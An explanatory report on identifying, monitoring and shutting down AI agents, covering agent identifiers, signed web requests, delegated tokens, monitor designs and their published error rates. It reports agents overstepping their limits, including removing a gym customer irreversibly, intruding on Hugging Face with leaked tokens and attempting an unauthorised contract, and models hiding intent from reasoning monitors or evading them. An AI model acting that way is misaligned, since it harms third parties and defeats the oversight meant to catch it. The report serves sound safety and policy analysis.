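# Monitoring, reputation records and shutdown controls for preventing AI agent incidents

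## How could identifying an agent help to stop it before it does more harm?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, it can log in to a gym's website and book a class, rather than just describe the timetable as a chatbot would. Agents act on websites and in accounts that belong to other people, so when one goes wrong it often harms someone who never chose to use it. One proposal for limiting this harm is to give every agent an identifier, a unique string that others can use to look up information about it. A website harmed by an agent could then find out who runs it and ask them to stop it.

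*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC News report about an August 2026 case in Australia, in which a man named Andrew asked an agent to book gym classes for him. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed another customer from the list while testing what it could do, and that he was now third. Alarmed, Andrew asked it to undo this. According to the broadcaster NDTV, the agent answered that it could not add the person back.

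Andrew was the user, the person for whom the agent acts. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can end its process. This agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people mostly run for themselves, so Andrew was probably the operator too. AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026) reported that the agent used Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic was the model provider, the company that serves the model an agent calls. The gym's booking system was the service, a term for any website, program interface or platform on which an agent acts. The customer who lost a place in the queue had none of these roles.

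In business use, these roles often belong to separate organisations. A travel company might run a booking agent for its customers, buy the model from a second company, and send the agent to an airline's website. Each party then sees a different part of what happens. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, while the model provider holds logs that tie every model call to an account, but neither can match its records to the other's. A service can therefore detect and even stop a harmful action without finding out who is behind it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in 2026, but the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

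### From harm to shutdown

Stopping a harmful agent for good takes six steps. Someone has to notice the harm, identify the agent, and tell a person who can act. That person then has to decide what to do, stop the agent, and keep it stopped. Each step requires different tools, and different parties usually control them.

| Link | Tool | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Monitor: a person or program that inspects an agent's actions and raises alerts or blocks | Service, operator or model provider |
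| Identify the agent | Agent identifier | The operator or a registry issues it; the service reads it |
| Tell someone who can act | Contact details linked to the identifier; a channel for incident reports | Service |
| Decide | Activity logs; reports from other services | Operator, sometimes the model provider or a regulator |
| Stop the agent | Kill switch: any control that halts an agent or removes its ability to act | The operator can end the process; the model provider can refuse its calls; a service can shut it out of that service only |
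| Keep it stopped | Revocation, which cancels a credential (the secret or token that gives access) before it expires; a reputation registry, a shared record of agents' past conduct | Every service the agent might try next |

Identifying an agent helps to stop it only if someone reports the agent to its operator, the operator reads the report, and the operator has a reliable way to shut the agent down.

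If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is proportional to the time it takes to notice the problem, identify the agent, tell its operator, decide what to do and stop it. An identifier shortens only the identifying and telling. Suppose a forum needs an hour to notice spam and two days to trace and reach the operator, who then needs half an hour to decide and act. A working identifier could cut the spam from about fifty hours' worth to an hour and a half's. If the agent does all its damage in the first minute, the identifier prevents none of it. An identifier wouldn't have helped in the gym case either, because the other customer had already lost their place when Andrew learned of the harm. He heard about it from the agent itself, knew whose agent it was, and could presumably have halted it on the spot.

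### One malfunctioning agent on several services

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest worked example of slow identification. In that paper, an ID combines an identifier with attributes, which can be any information relevant to the agent, such as the name of the organisation running it, documentation of the underlying system or a link to past incidents. The identifier refers to an instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own user and history. In the simplest format considered, the identifier has a first part shared by all copies of a system and a second part unique to the copy. Each instance gets its own identifier because copies of the same system behave differently, for example when one user gives harmful instructions, an attacker hijacks another user's copy, or a third copy malfunctions.

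In their scenario "Shutting Down Malfunctioning Agents", a user has an agent that continually recommends things to watch and buy. To do this, it uses search engines, discussion forums and other services, and presents its ID to each. It then starts to misbehave without the user's knowledge, either by chance or through prompt injection, where instructions in text the agent reads redirect it. It spams forums, sends services malformed or excessive requests, and tries prompt injections on other agents.

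Each service flags the problem, blocks the agent and uses its ID to notify the deployer. The paper uses "deployer" for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which corresponds to the operator in this report. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user.

Much of an identifier's value is that it lets an operator connect reports about the same agent. Forty strange posts are a nuisance to a forum, and garbled queries are a minor fault for a search engine to log. But if both report the same identifier to the operator, the operator has good reason to think that a single instance has gone wrong, and knows which of perhaps thousands of running copies to halt.

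Chan and colleagues compare their scheme with the ways services already shut out troublesome users. A service can revoke the agent's API token, the string that a program presents to gain access to the service's program interface. It can also block the IP address, the network address from which the requests come. Both measures protect only that service and leave the agent free to go to the next. They also do not help anyone connect the incidents. The forum and the search engine issued different tokens, so they could compare their records and still not learn that they had the same visitor. IP addresses are not much better, since they can change and several people can share one.

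Such blocks can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, gives the example of an imaginary personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Some companies have stopped trying to tell agents apart. United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after seeing unintended purchases and account changes, among other problems, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. With instance-level identifiers, an airline could block only the copy of an agent that misbehaves.

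More simply, the services could notify the user, who could switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues accept that this may work where the software makes malfunctions easy to see. They want IDs as a backup for users who are careless or who rarely check the many agents they have running in the background.

The paper notes two weaknesses in the scenario. It is unclear how much harm the disruption would do, and the deployer might not respond to the services' notices. The second weakness seems more serious, because everything after the notice depends on that one organisation's willingness to act. The scenario also assumes that a deployer exists. When users run agents on their own or rented hardware, there is no intermediary company to issue the ID or receive the complaint. The paper only sketches a solution for that case, a free, automated service that would issue IDs. It is modelled on Let's Encrypt,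 which issues the certificates that prove a website's identity.

Identifiers can also mislead investigators. Unless services can verify IDs, an attacker's agent could use someone else's ID while sending spam, and an innocent user would be blamed and have few ways to contest it. Chan and colleagues conclude that investigators should probably not treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

In a companion scenario about scam phone calls, the same paper notes that police could instead ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so on a conservative view IDs would save time but not make anything newly possible. Chocron and colleagues, considering the investigators' side, similarly judge that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. But each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can generate incidents faster than people can run inquiries.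 If that is right, saving time is a real benefit, and it is the one the arithmetic above would predict.

### How the proposal developed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) presents identifiers as one of three measures. The others are real-time monitoring, which flags and may block bad behaviour as it occurs, and activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. In the paper's example of how identifiers could help, members of the public report an agent that is running financial scams. A regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to a record describing the agent, then asks the deployer to investigate further or shut the agent down.

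The same paper raised problems that better labelling does not solve. Agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. An agent may also start other agents for parts of its task, and halting the original could leave these running. The paper notes a lack of methods for determining when an agent has created another. Real-time monitoring catches only what can be recognised immediately, so it works better for enforcing clear rules and usage caps than for detecting slow or scattered harm.

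The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote about the subject for general readers in a July 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". *IDs for AI Systems* credits him with the idea for its malfunctioning-agent scenario. He discussed possible means of control again in an October 2024 podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

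*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent identifiers to process IDs, the numbers an operating system uses to track and restrict running programs. The paper also describes other shared systems: oversight layers, which let a person or program review and reject an agent's actions; channels for reporting incidents; and rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. It notes that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas an oversight layer or a rollback helps its first adopter straight away. For example, a forum gains little from reading identifiers while most agents don't have one.

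Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) wrote in August that the infrastructure to identify, track and control agents was still lacking, though many protocols were in development. A workshop that informed their article produced a design resembling a licence plate. An agent registers with a third party and receives an identifier that reveals nothing by itself, but an injured party can ask the registry to trace it to a legally responsible person. Unlike a car, an agent can be copied, split into separate versions or merged with another, and the design has to handle this. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was still a recurring challenge at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes the internet's technical standards.

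### First harm, spread and repeat

These tools are less able to prevent an agent's first harmful act than later ones. When the recommendation agent posts its first piece of spam, its record is clean and no service has a complaint to send. An identifier can influence that first act only indirectly, by making operators more careful because they expect someone to trace the damage to them, or by giving services grounds to restrict agents without one. *IDs for AI Systems* favours a mild restriction in which a service limits how many requests an unidentified agent may make but still lets it in.

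Other measures address the first harm more directly. Commenting on the gym case, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), observed that the agent had achieved its task in a way the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. It advised individuals to keep a person reviewing and approving what agents do, particularly where other people may be affected. It advised companies to scan their software for vulnerabilities and properly authenticate the people who use it. These measures work before the agent acts and don't require anyone to know whose agent it is. If prevention fails, a rollback may repair some of the damage, but Chan and colleagues note that some actions are practically impossible to undo.

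Identifiers help most when an agent's harm could spread from one service to others. By the time a forum reports an agent, the forum has already been harmed, but a shop or a search engine may not have been, and shutting the agent down quickly can prevent that harm. The benefit grows with the number of services the agent has yet to reach and with the time it would take to reach them.

Preventing a repeat is harder, because an identifier for one instance stops being effective when that instance ends. A user could paste the old instance's inputs into a new one, which would have a new identifier with no link to the old. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this workaround. An operator could look for it by comparing the inputs of a user's different instances, but they consider that invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. A lasting block would have to follow the user or the operator,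 so it would need personal information, which Chan and colleagues would attach to an ID only where the stakes are high.

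## How is an action tied to a particular agent?

A report about a spamming agent helps only if the identifier on the spam belongs to the agent that posted it. A service therefore needs an identifier that refers to one agent, and proof that the agent presenting it is the one it refers to.

### What an identifier contains

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues join the system and instance parts of an ID with a colon, so `shopbot3:81f2` would refer to copy 81f2 of a system called shopbot3. An operator could add other details, such as the exact time the copy started running.

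Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that operators start by attaching three attributes to this string: a system card, which is the developer's description of the system; a database of incidents involving that system; and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. If future agents run for long periods, operators could also link to a record of the individual instance's incidents. The system-wide record is less specific, but it is the only one available for an instance that has just started.

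Only the attributes contain information about conduct, and they can be wrong even when the identifier is genuine. They can go out of date, for example. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An auditor could provide a more current attribute by checking the agent's history for prompt injections while it runs and issuing a certificate, but the auditor would have to see everything the user and the agent had exchanged.

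### Forged and misused identifiers

Chan and colleagues consider three ways a service could receive a false identifier, and most of the defences against them rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

The encryption that protects ordinary web connections already prevents anyone from tampering with an identifier on its way to the service, for example by changing `81f2` to `81f3`.

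An attacker could also invent an identifier and claim that a reputable operator issued it. To prevent this, operators can sign the identifiers they issue, and a trusted third party can confirm which public key belongs to which operator.

Finally, an attacker could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to a different agent. To prevent this, the operator's signature has to cover both the identifier and the agent's particular message, so that it fails when someone attaches it to another message. If the signature covered only the identifier, the attacker could copy both. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard that binds statements about origin to pieces of content such as images.

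These defences assume that the issuer is honest, but an operator can put false information in an identifier and still sign it correctly. Chan and colleagues leave to future work how to decide which issuers to trust.

### A signed web request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for identifying automated web traffic, puts several of these defences into practice. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google describe it in an IETF draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Suppose that a travel company's agent visits an airline's website:

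1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. The signed parts include the airline's domain name, the address of the company's key directory, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The airline's server fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint. It then checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if for example the directory is offline, "unverified".
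4. The airline applies its own policy. It can allow, slow down or block requests from agents that use that directory, or group its logs by directory address.

This scheme identifies a company by the web address where the airline found the company's key, so the company can change its keys and remain recognisable. The airline has to store each key with its address. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, it could attribute one company's request to another, and the wrongly named company would have no way to notice.

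Anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there. A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature must cover at least the airline's domain name and the directory address. If it covers only these, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any request to the same site until it expires, which is why Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The agent's software can restrict which requests the signature works for by also signing the page address and the type of request.

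The signature does not cover the content of a request, such as the text of a forum post, unless the software adds a digest (a short code computed from the content) and signs that too. The draft does not require a digest, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and computing one would slow down large uploads. This leaves a significant gap for investigating incidents, because a forum with only a minimal signature could show that the travel company's key signed a request to the forum that day, but not that the company's agent wrote the offending post.

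### A token that names both the user and the agent

Web Bot Auth doesn't show who an agent is acting for, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification. Account logins partly supply this information. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that a service that requires a login can already attribute an agent's actions to the user's account. But the account may be pseudonymous, and if the agent uses its user's login, the service's records may not show whether the person or the agent acted.

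A delegated access token can record both. OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account with another, has an extension for this called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which dates from 2020. Suppose a gym member wants an agent to manage her bookings:

1. The member logs in and agrees that the agent may manage her bookings.
2. The agent's software sends two tokens to the gym's authorisation server, the computer that issues access tokens. One represents the member and the other represents the agent.
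3. The server returns a new signed token. It names the member as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor", and it lists the service where the token is valid, the permitted actions and an expiry time.
4. The agent sends this token with its booking request. The booking system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, carries out the request if they allow it, and logs both names.

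The token proves that the authorisation server accepted this agent as acting for this member, within those permissions. It does not prove that the member wanted a particular action, because an agent that follows injected instructions still holds a valid token. The permissions also work only if the service enforces them. A token limited to the member's own bookings would not protect other customers if the booking system let any logged-in user remove any booking.

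Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, including a thief. A service could also ask for a signed request. The token would then show who the agent was acting for, and the signature would show whose key signed the request.

### What counts as the same agent

An agent is software, so people can pause, copy or retrain it, or combine it with other agents. Chan and colleagues suggest how an operator could assign identifiers in each case.

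| What happens | Suggested identifier |
|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the old identifier, or issue a new one that links to it |
| A user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions, creating two branches | A separate identifier for each branch, with links to the original |
| Software combines several instances into a new one | A new identifier that links to those of the parts |
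| A user fine-tunes the system, training it further on other data | A new system part that links to the original system's |

The main consideration is whether past behaviour helps to predict future behaviour. A reloaded session keeps its old history, including any malicious instructions it has read, so its old incidents are still relevant. Two branches can diverge, but they share all their history from before the split. If a prompt injection reached the agent before the split, an operator who halts only the reported branch would leave the other running with the same injected text. The operator could use the links between identifiers to find the other branch.

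An operator can create these links only for events it can observe. If a user writes a program that combines instances from two companies, neither company can tell that they form a third agent. The same problem arises when an agent uses sub-agents from several providers. In Chan and colleagues' scam-call scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents at different companies, and each sub-agent's ID names its deployer and links to the original agent. The telephone service stores the ID with its record of each call, so police can follow the links back to the user. This works only if every provider learns which agent requested the sub-agent and passes that information on. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could pick providers that don't issue IDs, and suggest that telephone services could refuse access to agents without them.

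Existing standards can record part of such a chain. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can see that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. OAuth tokens can list earlier actors as well as the current one, which could help an investigator, though the standard requires services to ignore the earlier ones when deciding whether to grant access.

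Sharing a credential creates the opposite problem, because many agents then look like one. If a company gives all its agents the same key, a service that blocks the key blocks every customer's agent, as in Cloudflare's example of the assistant with four clients. Meunier and Major advise companies that want to distinguish two agents to give each its own key and directory. But their draft doesn't require a separate key for every running copy. If a company signs all its traffic with one key, services can identify the system but not the instance, to use Chan and colleagues' distinction. If a forum then reported that one of the company's agents was sending spam, the company would have to search its own logs to find out which.

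### How many agents identify themselves

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

Websites also had limited technical means of recognising agents. For seven of the 30 agents, developers published both a stable user-agent string (the name a program gives when it requests a page) and the IP addresses the agent uses. Six agents used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local IP addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves in ways their developers have not made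 public.

Signing has probably spread a little since then. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with it for one of its agents, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can check signatures. According to the explainer, the specifications were due for review by the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's document was still a working-group draft on 1 September.

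Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare's Agent Readiness Score* says adoption of Web Bot Auth is "almost zero" outside Cloudflare's own sites. The figure seems to count websites that publish a key directory. A website needs a directory to send signed requests, but not to check the signatures on requests it receives, so the figure is weak evidence of how many services could recognise a signed agent. Many more services may be able to, because one traffic-filtering company can check signatures for all its customers. More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. The main gap seems to be that too few agents sign their requests.

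The same Cloudflare article reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure includes both agents acting for users and crawlers, which collect pages for search engines and AI training, so it does not show how many agents go unidentified.

### Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

A website can sometimes recognise an agent without its cooperation. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how visitors' software connected, what information it sent with each request, and how visitors moved the mouse, typed and clicked. The site included small tasks to bring out differences between visitors. For example, one button appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel, which showed whether a visitor found the button that way or read it from the page's code.

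The researchers sent six kinds of agent to the site, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, along with human visitors and three traditional crawlers. A simple classifier using all the recorded features identified every type of visitor correctly. It was less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score just above 60% after three requests. The F1 score combines how many visitors of a type the classifier finds with how often its labels are right.

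Kang and colleagues' method scored perfectly on one purpose-built site, but it may do worse on ordinary websites, where pages differ and agents change with each update. It also identifies only the type of agent. A forum could learn that a spammer was using Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, but thousands of people may run that software. The method could still support a system of identifiers, because a service has to know that a visitor is an agent before it can ask for an identifier. A missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is an agent, since most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

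### Why an agent's operator might prefer anonymity

An agent's operator decides whether it identifies itself, but most of the benefits of identification go to others. Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block, so United Airlines' ban on unauthorised agents, for example, is easiest to enforce against them. Staufer and colleagues found that one developer, Browser Use, promotes its agent as able to browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots. They also report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user is doing what a human assistant would do.

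One response is to reward agents that identify themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest letting them skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each website publish a file of its terms for different kinds of agent. In its example, a personal agent that doesn't log in can read up to 100,000 tokens (small units of text) a day, while a subscriber's agent with a valid delegation token has no limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests that websites direct agents to a separate entrance where they can present credentials. These incentives seem more promising than just asking agents to identify themselves, but they won't attract an operator whose agent can already do everything it needs while passing as a person.

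People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue them an ID, but Web Bot Auth requires only a key and a web address where they can publish it. A service can then recognise the agent when it returns, but may not learn whom to contact. If Andrew's agent had signed its requests to the gym using an address with no name attached, the gym could have blocked that address but might not have known whom to call. The owner could also have moved the agent to a new address after the block.

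People can also lend their identifiers. The borrower's agent would then pass every technical check because it would be using a genuine key with the owner's permission. Chan and colleagues expect the risk of a lasting bad record to discourage lending, but they point out that an identified agent could instead buy something and hand it over, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Careless sharing may be more common than deliberate lending. Meunier and Major warn companies against asking users to paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools, since anyone who obtains such a signature can reuse it.

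### Privacy

An identifier that lets a forum and a search engine report the same agent could also let them follow its user. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that websites use to track people from one site to another. A personal agent that runs for months might reveal its user's health concerns, shopping and travel. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent and the user through it.

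Companies may also want to add more data to the identifier over time. If certain users' agents seem more likely to commit fraud, a service has a reason to ask for information about users and rank them by it. Chan and colleagues warn that this could unfairly exclude some groups, citing automated filters for abusive language that are biased against African American English. Even if nobody attaches personal data to the identifier, the operator may keep a table that links each identifier to a customer account. Hackers could steal that table, and a government could force the operator to hand it over.

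The main technical reply is selective disclosure, which means showing each party only the attributes it needs. A bank might learn that a real person is responsible for an agent, but only the authorities could obtain that person's name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name, much as the registry does in the licence-plate design.

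Selective disclosure hides the attributes but not the identifier, so two services that see the same identifier can still combine their records. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they are strictly necessary, and against tying a key to a specific person. That advice conflicts with giving every instance a permanent identifier, because a personal agent's key would in effect be tied to its user.

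As a possible compromise, the operator could give each instance a different identifier at each service. The forum and the search engine couldn't match their records, but the operator could still see that both complaints concerned the same instance and halt it. The services would then depend on the operator to act, because they would have no common identifier with which to warn each other if it ignored their complaints. The operator would still hold the table linking identifiers to customers, so this would do little to protect users from a government that demanded the table.

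The other reply is to require identifiers only for consequential actions. Chan and colleagues give large financial transactions and contacting people as examples. This addresses state access more directly, because an operator can't hand over a record it never created. But it leaves some harm uncovered. In their scenario of the malfunctioning recommendation agent, the requirement probably wouldn't cover the search engines it overloaded, which would have to rely on the agent's operator to identify it voluntarily.

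## How well can harmful agents be detected while they are acting?

A service can't report an agent until someone notices that the agent is doing harm. How soon they notice depends on where the monitor runs, what it inspects and how many false alarms its owner can tolerate.

### What each party can see

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a company whose agent processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so the work can continue. Company policy may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to do that.

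The software vendor would probably see an ordinary renewal by an existing customer. The operator could recognise the problem because it knows what task it set. The model provider could too, since the instructions and the proposed payment both pass through its model. A sensor on the company's network would record little more than an encrypted connection to a familiar vendor.

| Where the monitor sits | What it can see | What it misses |
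|---|---|---|
| Service | Requests it receives, the account behind them, changes to its own data | The user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, what the agent does elsewhere |
| Operator | The task, the agent's actions and their results, sometimes its reasoning | Harm to others that the results don't mention |
| Model provider | Instructions, reasoning and proposed actions, across all its customers | What a program does once it runs on a customer's computer; steps that use another company's model |
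| Network or device sensor | Connections, running programs, file changes, logins | The purpose of an action; usually the content of encrypted traffic |

A service has difficulty detecting a harmful agent that holds a valid credential. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents used real Hugging Face users' access tokens that were exposed online. Checking the tokens would not have revealed the intruders, because the tokens were genuine.

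How much a model provider can see of an agent's activity depends on where the agent's software and model run. If a company runs the software on its own computers and calls a remote model, the provider receives the text the software sends, but the company controls the machine where commands run. If the company also runs the model, no outside provider sees anything.

Providers have the advantage of seeing many customers at once. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who spread a harmful task over several sessions, accounts and tools so that each step looks acceptable. A monitor that checks one session at a time would miss such a task.

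Sensors are useful because they record what happened, regardless of what the agent writes about it. They raised alerts about OpenAI's agents in June and July 2026. The first alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports in turn, but staff decided at the time that the run could continue.

### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a built-in list lets through tools that only read or search files, and that edits inside the project folder also go through because the user can review them later. Rules are fast and can block an action before it happens, but they ignore context, and their strictness depends on who writes them. By June 2026, about half of active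 command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode does not apply the broadest of these rules.

Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline of normal behavior. For example, a forum might flag an account that suddenly posts a hundred times as often as usual. Anomaly detection can catch kinds of harm that nobody has written a rule for, but a new instance has no history to compare with, and an honest agent with an unusual task may look suspicious. A detector usually alerts only after the first harmful actions, because it needs several events to detect a pattern. The service can then block later requests.

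A third kind of monitor is a model that judges each proposed action. In auto mode, a second model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and removed the material because it might contain injected instructions.

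The judge first does a quick yes-or-no check, and reasons at length only about actions that this check flags. When the judge blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person to take over. If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the process instead.

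*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. Auto-review checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it does not detect harm done inside it.

A judge that reads a command may fail to predict its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had requested. In one, a deployment program also overwrote source code, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the judge what changed. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with this evidence, about the same as without it. The method suits files and databases, which an operator can copy.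 It would be harder to use for an airline booking, because the operator has no copy of the airline's system to test on.

The fourth kind of monitor reads the agent's reasoning. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they act, and a second model can search it for signs of deception or a plan to get around a restriction. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Only a party with access to the reasoning can do this, usually the model provider and not the service. The monitor can block an action if it finishes before the agent sends the command, but otherwise it can only alert someone.

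The GPT-6 Astra system card compares monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Highly destructive actions are often obvious without the reasoning. But if a model does poor work on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed deliberately. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss harm that the model never writes about. OpenAI uses the version that reads both.

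A model's reasoning is not always reliable evidence of its intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" mostly taught them to hide their intent, and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did. OpenAI also found that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to, but these tests do not show how often it would do so without instruction. Anthropic's action judge avoids the problem of hidden intent, because the model still has to issue the harmful command.

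### Published error rates

A monitor can miss harmful activity or flag harmless activity. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates for both errors for the judges in their coding agents, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of Anthropic's judge.

| Monitor | What the test used | Sample | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
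|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Auto mode | Stress-test scenarios | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
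| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | Not stated | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Not stated | – | 0.9% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. However, it is based on only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

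One test compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time and auto mode 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic found that users approve 97% of approval requests in practice, which suggests that many hardly read them.

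The same article also reports on sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, measured how well auto mode detects deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed.

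The stress test's 81% miss rate is not directly comparable with the earlier figures because the test counted every action the agent took, including those that auto mode allows without consulting the judge. Its 128 scenarios also varied how much an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge. Of the actions that did reach the judge, it missed 70.3%. Constructed scenarios may be harder than ordinary work, but the result shows that a monitor's error rate can depend heavily on the test.

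Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, because such actions are rare in real traffic. Their 0.9% figure for false positives is best read as an upper limit, because users approve almost everything and Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the requests it refused.

### Why most alerts can be false

When harmful sessions are rare, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a model provider handles 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

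- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alerts that are right: 90 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 1.8%

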